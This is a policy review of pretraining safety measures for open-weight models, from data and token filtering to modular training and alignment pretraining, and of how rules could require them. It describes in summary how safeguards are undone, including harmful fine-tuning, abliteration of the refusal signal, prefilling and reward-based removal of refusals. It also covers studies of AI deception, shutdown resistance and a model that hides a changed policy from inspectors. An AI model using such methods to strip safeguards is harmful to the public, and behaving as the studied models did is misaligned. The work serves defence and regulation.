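Before any attack, filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to test, so the researchers removed medical text instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. The gap was smaller for smaller models.

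They also tried removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. For example, such a filter could remove a phrase about *E. coli* from an article about growing vegetables with little water. Filtering tokens increased the handicap at the largest size from about 30 times to more than 7,000 times. It also reduced ability in biology less for the same loss of medical ability.

Token filtering also worked better than document filtering when Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. A developer who plans to add refusal training may therefore do better to filter by token.

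*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the difference between filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, saw the same effect in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Filtered models improved only 36 percent as much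 as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

Results on durability are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, and this restored almost all of the lost ability at every size. The computation required rose steeply with model size, from less than half an exaFLOP (a billion billion calculations) for the 150-million-parameter model to between 14 and 24 for the 3-billion-parameter one, but the most expensive recovery still cost less than $80. The sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find them. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on harmless data, laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, also closed 63 percent of its gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations, although the same training improved the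 unfiltered model too.

Experiments with medical text found filtering less durable than *Deep Ignorance* did. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, though undoing the best form of token filtering took 13 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training data in *DETER*, a paper mainly about strengthening filters. Their filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Their smallest model, with a ninth as many parameters, needed 130,000, so filtering didn't protect the larger model any better.

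The results probably differ partly because the researchers defined recovery differently. In both medical studies, they counted a model as recovered once it could predict the words of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could. Learning style and stock phrases helps a great deal with this task, and a model picks them up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which is closer to what an attacker would want to know. Their models were also larger and had been trained on far more text, so an attacker had more to restore. But no one has run both measurements on the same models, and the claim of a tenfold advantage over post-training defences still rests largely on one set of experiments.

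A filter's mistakes could also matter more in larger models. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this lowered the models' ability in general. They warn that the favourable trend might reverse at some size, because very capable models may learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

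AI companies have the means to find out, and some may already know. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, says that most academic and non-profit groups can't afford such experiments. She says companies can, but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly to protect their competitive position and partly because of copyright. OpenAI has said that it filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, and especially for hazardous knowledge about biology. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what OpenAI and other leading developers had published about their filtering, and found no precise account of what any of them had removed, how much, or how they had checked that it worked.

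## Other safety measures applied during pretraining

Document filtering removes harmless text along with the dangerous, and a model can still learn from whatever the filter misses. Researchers have tried several other measures that might count as safety measures under a rule about pretraining. Some also limit what the model knows, while others leave the knowledge in place and shape what the model tends to do with it, for example by including thousands of polite refusals in the pretraining text. This difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, because an attacker may need only a few examples to change how a model tends to behave.

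### Filtering word by word

Rathi and Radford tried two versions of their token filter. The milder version leaves medical words in the training text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stricter version replaces those words with a placeholder. Undoing the stricter version took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU unlearning, while undoing the milder version took only three times as much.

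Classifying single words is harder than classifying whole documents. To classify words, Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text using the internal features of a Google model, then trained a small classifier on those labels. This classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.94 for their document classifier. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore find it hard to teach such a model to discuss one removed subject and refuse questions about another.

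Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at about one billion parameters and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. Undoing it took 230,000 tokens of medical text, a little over twice as much as undoing document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, it took almost nine times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to bring the model's predictions of medical papers up to the unfiltered model's level, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The model also lost somewhat more biology than with filtering alone. The added resistance is still small in absolute terms, since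 2.09 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about eight times that length, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than one trained with token filtering.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A developer can also let the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part of the network that can be deleted before release. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the basic technique. The training program uses gradients to calculate how to adjust each weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so the developer controls which weights each kind of text can change.

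In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version called selective gradient masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of the weights in each layer for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights changed. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

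Recovering the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other articles. It took the same number for a model trained with a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and 50 for a model that had been made to unlearn biology with RMU. The pretraining method made training on general subjects about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

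Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. Here, once the labelled stories had trained the reserved weights to handle Spanish, the unlabelled stories mostly changed those same weights.

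Roland and colleagues tested a related design, GRAM, on more realistic subjects. They attached small modules to each layer of the model, one each for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With correct labels, deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. When the researchers labelled only half the data, GRAM did much better than filtering. With its modules deleted, the model predicted text on the unwanted subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model.

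A developer could delete GRAM's modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data per subject to test tampering, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the removed ability. They also don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the network.

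These methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models that already had it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to each layer, trained the model to send dangerous text to the new experts, deleted those experts, and then used RMU on the dangerous knowledge that remained. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered the score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2 to 32.4 percent. After 250 million tokens of further fine-tuning, the score was 42.8 percent, while a model protected by RMU alone had risen back to 78.3 percent.

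That comparison provides little evidence about attackers. Jin and colleagues restored the extra experts before the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so most of whatever the model relearned about biology went into the part they then removed. They also left life-science material out of the fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the extra experts and can fine-tune on any data. The experiment does show that a developer can continue ordinary post-training without bringing most of the knowledge back, but the method is closer to unlearning than to a pretraining measure.

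### Rewriting harmful text

Measures that shape a model's tendencies rest on the opposite idea, that a model should see harmful material in a setting that teaches it how to respond. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of them. One page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with little more than a caption. The model rewrote it as a conversation in which a mother explains to her child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as short educational articles about ethics.

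They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this material. All the models then had ordinary safety training, after which almost none complied with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on harmless school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
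|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8 |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0 |

Maini and colleagues reduced the figure to about 8 percent by also scattering a special warning tag through harmful text during pretraining. Software running the model can then drop draft answers that the model is likely to follow with the tag. This works well for a company that runs its own model, but people who run a private copy can use software that skips this step.

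In the second row of the table, the model trained only on safe pages complied more often than the one trained on everything, which seems to contradict the case for filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model has to recognise what is wrong with a rude or hateful request to refuse it, and that it learns this partly from bad examples. They suggest it can refuse a question about a removed technical subject just by noticing that the subject is unfamiliar. Filtering out everything unpleasant therefore differs from filtering out virology, and a rule that required "safe" training data without specifying what to remove could make models worse.

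Researchers have not settled when this material should enter training either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used much the same data and model size to compare starting the measures at the beginning, a fifth or three fifths of the way through. In models tested before any fine-tuning on mathematics, starting partway through worked best when the model generated text in the usual way, while starting at the beginning worked best with software that used the warning tags. Training on safe text throughout again produced the least safe model straight after pretraining.

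Both studies tested fine-tuning on harmless data, and Sam and colleagues also tested prompts designed to defeat refusals. Neither study fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, which is what someone trying to remove the safeguards would do.

### Training on examples of good conduct

Alignment pretraining aims to shape how an AI system itself behaves, for instance whether it deceives its developers or resists being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models pick up bad behaviour from the many stories and articles about dangerous AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1 percent synthetic documents, in which AI systems face a tempting choice and behave well. They then tested the models on thousands of short scenarios, each with one good and one bad option.

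The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31 percent. Training on the synthetic documents also reduced bad choices in textbook scenarios that the researchers had not used to write them. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34 percent of the time and the model trained on the synthetic documents did so 9 percent of the time. Adding the documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

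Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from behaving well over a long task. The effect lasted through harmless fine-tuning, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Training on bad examples is closer to what a hostile fine-tuner would do. The researchers got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training. The measure therefore takes little compute, but this result also weakens the case for a legal requirement that applies before training starts.

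Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this late version in much larger models, including one with about 110 billion parameters. (Midtraining comes between the main part of pretraining and post-training.) They invented a job in which the model chooses crews for trading voyages, and trained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

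The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter 13 percent of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules about as often as before, so an inspector who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

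### Why habits are easier to change than knowledge

The amount of fine-tuning data needed does not always differ between the two kinds of measure. The 164 examples came to less than 100,000 tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up on medical text after about 100,000. However, their model was about a hundredth of the size, and the criteria for success were very different.

How easily a safety measure can be undone depends partly on what the attacker has to supply. Examples of a model answering harmful requests are much easier to produce than accurate material on some weapons, and some attacks need no training at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two of these on models with defences added after pretraining. Abliteration disables the internal signal associated with refusing, and prefilling writes the first words of a compliant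 answer and lets the model continue. Fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests succeeded against the defences alone, compared with 16 to 97 percent when these attacks were used. The paper concludes that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge. A model trained to behave safely during pretraining still has that knowledge, and anyone with its weights can try the same attacks.

### Which measures a rule could name

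Document filtering is the only pretraining measure mature enough for a rule to specify now. Researchers have tested it against long hostile fine-tuning on a close stand-in for dangerous biology, and at least one large developer says it has used it. Word-level filtering refines this method and may well prove better, but the published tests only cover models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and use medicine as a substitute. A rule that requires filtering could reasonably let developers choose whether to filter documents or words.

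Removable modules are promising where training data is poorly labeled, which is likely to be common at web scale. Requiring them would be premature, because the largest test so far used a 5-billion-parameter model and a weak attacker, and Roland and colleagues expect the engineering to put some developers off. A rule could still accept them from a developer who shows that the published model resists tampering as well as one trained on filtered data. DETER is newer still, and its paper reports tests only on models of up to about one billion parameters.

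Rewritten text and examples of good conduct are also worth encouraging because they are fairly cheap and help protect the many people who would otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident when fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes. But no experiment described here shows that they stop someone who wants to misuse the model. If a rule listed them as equivalent to filtering, a developer could comply by adding 1 percent synthetic text near the end of training, and publish a model that still contained all the knowledge the rule was meant to keep out.

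## What pretraining measures fail to prevent

Even a rule that accepted only data filtering would not prevent all misuse. A filtered model can still use information about a subject removed from its training data if that information appears in its context, and anyone with the weights can train it further on that subject. Some harmful abilities also come from data that no developer would want to remove.

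### Dangerous material that a model reads later

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on risky biology. They wanted questions that experts could answer and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well once the prompt included the abstract. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, but no defence the researchers tested held up when they also fine-tuned the model.

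This weakness can be useful to the provider of a closed model, which could train on filtered data and then connect the model to a library of restricted papers only for approved scientists. A developer that publishes the weights cannot control what people connect to the model.

The test was easy because the researchers gave the model the passage containing the answer. Someone trying to make a weapon would need the model to find the right papers, notice which ones are unreliable and combine the rest. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders, and think the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

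Whether the gap matters to a novice is disputed. *Deep Ignorance* argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool adds little danger, since the person could do the searching. Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on filtering, now rejects that argument. In a forum post from autumn 2026, he writes that he had judged by the chatbots of summer 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). He can program, yet he still gains a great deal from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. He worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, which he considers insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

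A filtered model probably still helps a novice less than an unfiltered one would. Without the background knowledge, it seems more likely to choose a bad source or misread a good one, and people with no training in biology can't easily catch these mistakes. This disadvantage should shrink as models get better at research, and it may be close to nothing where a clear public account already exists.

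### The cost of teaching a model what it missed

Cheap fine-tuning is a problem for filtering too. The longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run many more.

If cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on Kimi K3 would cost about $20,000. The actual cost could well be lower, because Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights for each token and larger models may need fewer training examples. A cost of $20,000 would deter most lone amateurs, but not a well-funded group.

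Collecting the data may still cost an attacker more than the computing, though O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort spent on a collection relates to the damage it can do. A filter built to find risky documents on the web works as well for an attacker as for a developer. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they removed. A law that made developers publish what they filtered out would give attackers documents they would otherwise have to collect themselves.

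How much protection filtering gives depends on the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that before testing a model, developers describe the attackers they have in mind using six attributes, including technical skill, subject knowledge, money and time. Filtering protects most against people who know little about the subject, because they can't judge which documents to train on. A capable model would also help these people most, which is the best argument for filtering even though computing is cheap.

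O'Brien and colleagues tried to make relearning harder by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the risky papers to include errors and mixed these versions into the last part of pretraining. The models then learned the true material slightly more slowly, but the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to eliminate wrong answers.

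### OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of filtering in a leading open-weight model, and it is discouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets by about half.

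Before the release, the researchers attacked gpt-oss-120b as an adversary might if it had expert engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Rewarding compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, they also trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist data.

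Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four in-house biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, and lower on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit group, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so even that small difference may be an overestimate.

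They then tested the effect of filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests. OpenAI had not filtered o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so if filtering had worked, o4-mini should have done better in biology once the researchers had removed its refusals too, but the two models did about equally well. Wallace and colleagues write that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and Casper and colleagues list the case as one in which filtering was ineffective.

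The comparison does not support so strong a reading. It mainly tests the effect of halving some biology datasets, and a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. Most of the questions also tested laboratory skills that a model can learn from harmless biology texts, such as finding the mistake in an experimental procedure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not restore the documents the weapons filter had removed, and that doing so might have made the model more dangerous. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that filter achieved.

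They also suggest, more hopefully, that if twice as much biology data made little difference to o4-mini, an attacker who gives gpt-oss more of it may not gain much either. Legislators still face a problem, because OpenAI did filter its data. Without any changes, gpt-oss would probably have complied with a law that required filtering but didn't set a result to achieve.

### Narrow filters and broad ones

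Anthropic has also become less enthusiastic. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported the modest but selective success described earlier. O'Brien and colleagues note that the company mentioned filtering in its documentation for Claude Opus 4 that year. Yet Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction.

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company preferred classifiers that check requests and answers over filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information directly about weapons had made little difference. Making a model unhelpful for weapons work would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have done serious harm to its usefulness for legitimate science. Wei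 also expected models to rely more and more on their own research.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared the statement on an online forum, where people argued about it. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that Wei had left out details readers needed to judge the result, such as how careful the filter was, whether harmless biology documents had replaced the removed ones, and whether Anthropic had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another participant thought filtering was redundant because developers still have to stop a model from using dangerous information it finds online, and the same safeguard would stop it from using knowledge stored in its weights.

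The second objection is a good one for closed models but doesn't apply to open-weight models, because users can delete a classifier. Anthropic's experience is evidence that filtering a leading model's training data is difficult, but it doesn't give open-weight developers an alternative. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested making two versions of a model, a filtered one for general use and one trained further on the removed material for registered biologists. An open-weight developer could publish the first and keep the second on its own servers.

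Regulators would still have to choose between narrow and broad filters. From the published experiments, Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can build lasting protection, while removing a niche topic does not. For niche topics, they cite a study of filtered biological models by Wei and colleagues (2025, a different Wei). The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since less than $80 of fine-tuning restored most of what they had lost about viruses. A model that has learned everything around a small gap can probably fill it quickly. A rule that covered only the most dangerous documents would therefore be easy to follow but also easy to defeat, while a broader rule would take useful biology away from everybody.

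### Hacking and ordinary programming

In computer security, dangerous skills overlap even more with useful ones. A model that can read a large program, find its faults and test a repair has much of what it needs to exploit those faults. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises and saw at most a slight improvement on professional-level ones. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Because these weaknesses limited the model more than a lack of hacking knowledge did, filtering hacking material out of its pretraining data would have had little effect, and general progress could be expected to improve hacking ability too.

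In 2026, Moonshot noticed that one of its models was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and reinforcement learning tasks. It removed this material from both stages before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot's own test gives a model three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software. The released model, trained without the security material, solved 81.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. Further training with the security material therefore raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and removing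 that material prevented fewer than 10 points of the gain.

The figures may make filtering look weaker than it is. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, and the released model failed twice as many tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. The comparison therefore tests a filter applied late in training, and one applied from the start of pretraining might do better. The comparison also doesn't measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost ability.

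Moonshot aimed only to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It says it succeeded, because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak" and thinks headlines about curbed hacking skills obscure this. He is right that a model that solves four fifths of such hacking tasks is not safe. But a stronger filter would also make the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to find flaws in old software that nobody has checked for years.

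### Toxic text and bad habits

Filtering pretraining data has worked less well for controlling a model's behaviour than for limiting its knowledge. As noted earlier, Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest web pages complied with more harmful requests. According to O'Brien and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, after safety training, models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts.

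O'Brien and colleagues then attacked several of Maini's models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour also made them produce it. All the models in these studies had fewer than two billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. If it is right, it would justify a rule that covers technical subjects but not offensive language.

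### What a model can work out for itself

A sufficiently capable model may be able to reconstruct some of what a filter removed from its training data. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance*, a reader objected that a model trained on enough physics and chemistry might work out how to build a weapon it had never read about. The reader argued that the only way to prevent this would be to cripple the model's knowledge of science or its ability to reason.

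Some evidence supports this worry. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general facts from pieces of information in their training data. Nobody yet knows whether dangerous abilities can arise this way from documents that a realistic filter would let through, or how much the risk grows with model size.

Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence against the idea that models can infer what was filtered out. Their filters had a larger effect on larger models, but the effect should have shrunk with size if the models had been inferring the missing material. However, the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted medical text. Current models can reason at length before they answer, which is when reconstruction would matter most.

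How easily a model can infer knowledge that was filtered out of its training data probably depends largely on the kind of knowledge. Much of dangerous biology can't be deduced from general principles, such as which of several plausible steps fails in practice. Someone has to run the experiments and record the results. By contrast, anyone who can reason about a program's code can look for flaws in it directly. Inference is therefore a more immediate problem for filters against hacking than for filters against biological weapons, at least until AI systems can plan and interpret laboratory work well enough to replace the papers that were filtered out.

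### How the evidence differs between harms

The third column of the table gives a judgement of how far filtering would hinder someone who has the weights and is willing to fine-tune them. The fourth shows how much evidence supports that judgement.

| Harm | What tests of filtering found | Likely protection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Small models in O'Brien and colleagues' tests knew little and resisted long fine-tuning; halving some biology data had no clear effect on gpt-oss | Some, mainly against novices | Moderate: mostly one set of experiments with stand-in questions |
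| Help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Chen and colleagues found a modest loss of knowledge in a test that also covered biology | Unknown | Weak: no fine-tuning attack |
| Misuse of specialised protein models | Maiwald and colleagues removed much of the ability, then restored most of it cheaply with public data | Little | Moderate: models of several sizes, all fairly small |
| Hacking | Moonshot's model lost 9.5 points and still solved 81 percent of tasks | Little so far | Weak: one company's test of filtering late in training |
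| Toxic language and compliance with harmful requests | No consistent benefit, and sometimes more harmful answers | Little or none | Moderate: several studies, all of small models |
| Misconduct by the AI system itself | Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, and bad choices fell from 45 to 31 percent | Unknown | Weak: choices between written options |

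## Three ways to write the rule: prescribe the method, test the result or require disclosure

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss but found little benefit in its own comparison. A law that only required every developer to filter might achieve no more. Legislators could instead set a standard that the finished model must meet, or require each developer to write, follow and publish its own plan for controlling the danger.

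### Design, performance and management

A design standard prescribes how a firm makes its product. A performance standard sets a result the product must achieve in a defined test and leaves the method to the firm. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examined another approach, which few scholars had studied. A management-based rule requires a firm to plan how it will control a risk but leaves most of the plan's contents to the firm. A food processor, for instance, might have to identify the hazards in its plant and plan how to reduce them.

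The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* describes a later version of this scheme that adds general duty clauses, which require a firm to avoid catastrophes and penalise it if one happens. Such a clause would be weak on its own for open-weight models, because investigators might never establish which model an attacker had used, and a fine would not remove the copies from circulation. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) also doubts that after-the-fact liability suits general-purpose AI, because monitoring and enforcement are difficult.

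Most real rules mix these types. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, cites earlier work by Coglianese and others in which design and performance standards are two ends of a spectrum. Each clause below is close to a pure example of one type.

| Type of rule | Model clause for open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Design standard | Filter the listed subjects out of the pretraining data, and do not add them back in later training. |
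| Performance standard | Keep the model's score on the listed tests of dangerous ability below the set limit after the stated amount of tampering. |
| Management-based rule | Before release, publish your plan for controlling dangerous abilities, what you did to carry it out, what your tests found and why you judged the remaining risk acceptable. |

The second half of the design clause is meant for cases like Moonshot's, in which a model picked up dangerous skills after pretraining. The clause also needs a list of subjects, and a legislature would have to decide whether to list whole fields, such as virology, or only their most dangerous topics. If the legislature also set a minimum share of risky documents that the filter must catch, the clause would become somewhat more like a performance standard.

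The hardest part of writing the performance clause is setting how much tampering a model must withstand. Casper and colleagues mention tokens, training steps, computation and effort as possible measures, and say that no standard procedure exists. The amount chosen largely determines which models pass. Models protected only by ordinary refusal training or unlearning would fail a test of a few dozen steps. A test of a few thousand would probably also defeat the best post-training defences, though a model trained on well-filtered data might still pass. But an attack of that length costs little to run. If the test allowed everything a well-funded group could afford, perhaps no capable model would pass, and the clause would amount to a ban on publishing such models. A legislature may want that ban, but it should choose it deliberately when it sets the limit.

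The management-based clause would require developers to disclose how much data they filtered and how much computation they used to filter it. Casper and colleagues say developers often omit these details from their documentation. The clause would have to exempt the removed documents themselves from disclosure.

### Three developers under three rules

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each want to publish a model. The regulator uses a multiple-choice test of risky biology on which guessing scores 25 percent. Under the performance standard, evaluators fine-tune each model for 2,000 steps on risky papers, repeat the attack five times and keep the highest score, which must be below 60 percent.

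Alder filtered virology and related subjects out of the data it used to train a large model. Birch trained an equally large model on unfiltered data, then applied the strongest unlearning and tamper-resistance training it could find. Cedar trained a small model on unfiltered data to sort customers' emails, and that model never learned much biology.

| Model | Score before tampering | Score after tampering | Design standard | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
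|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: large, filtered | 38 | 54 | Passes | Passes | Passes if it publishes its plan and results |
| Birch: large, unfiltered, defended after pretraining | 30 | 78 | Fails | Fails | Passes if it publishes its plan and results |
| Cedar: small, unfiltered | 45 | 50 | Fails | Passes | Passes if it publishes its plan and results |

Birch's model has the lowest score before tampering, so a regulator who tested only intact models would rank the most dangerous of the three as the safest.

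Under the design standard, Alder doesn't have to change anything and has no reason to improve its filter. Birch has to train a new model from scratch, because it can't filter data that its model has already learned from. Cedar also has to pay to train a new model, which doesn't benefit the public because its existing model was never dangerous.

Cedar does better under the performance standard, since it only has to pay for a test. Birch can try to strengthen its defences, but no published method seems likely to lower its score from 78 to 60 without badly damaging the model. Birch will probably have to retrain on filtered data, or keep the weights private and sell access. Alder passes narrowly. If the regulator later raised the attack to 10,000 steps and Alder scored 66, it would need a broader filter for its next model, and would learn this only after paying to train the current one.

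Under the management-based rule, all three can publish their models. Cedar writes a short report explaining that its model has little knowledge of biology and that a cheap attack did not change this. Alder describes its filter. Birch has to disclose the score of 78 and explain why it is releasing the model anyway, and the embarrassment might lead it to wait. If it doesn't, the rule changes nothing unless the regulator can reject a bad plan. A regulator with that power would have to decide what counts as good enough, which the other two clauses specify in advance.

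### The case for a mandate

Filtering pretraining data is the most durable protection anyone has demonstrated for open weights, although the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments on fairly small models. A developer has only one chance to apply it, so a government that waits until a finished model looks dangerous can only forbid its release. Yet risk assessment relies heavily on testing models, often after they have been developed, according to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

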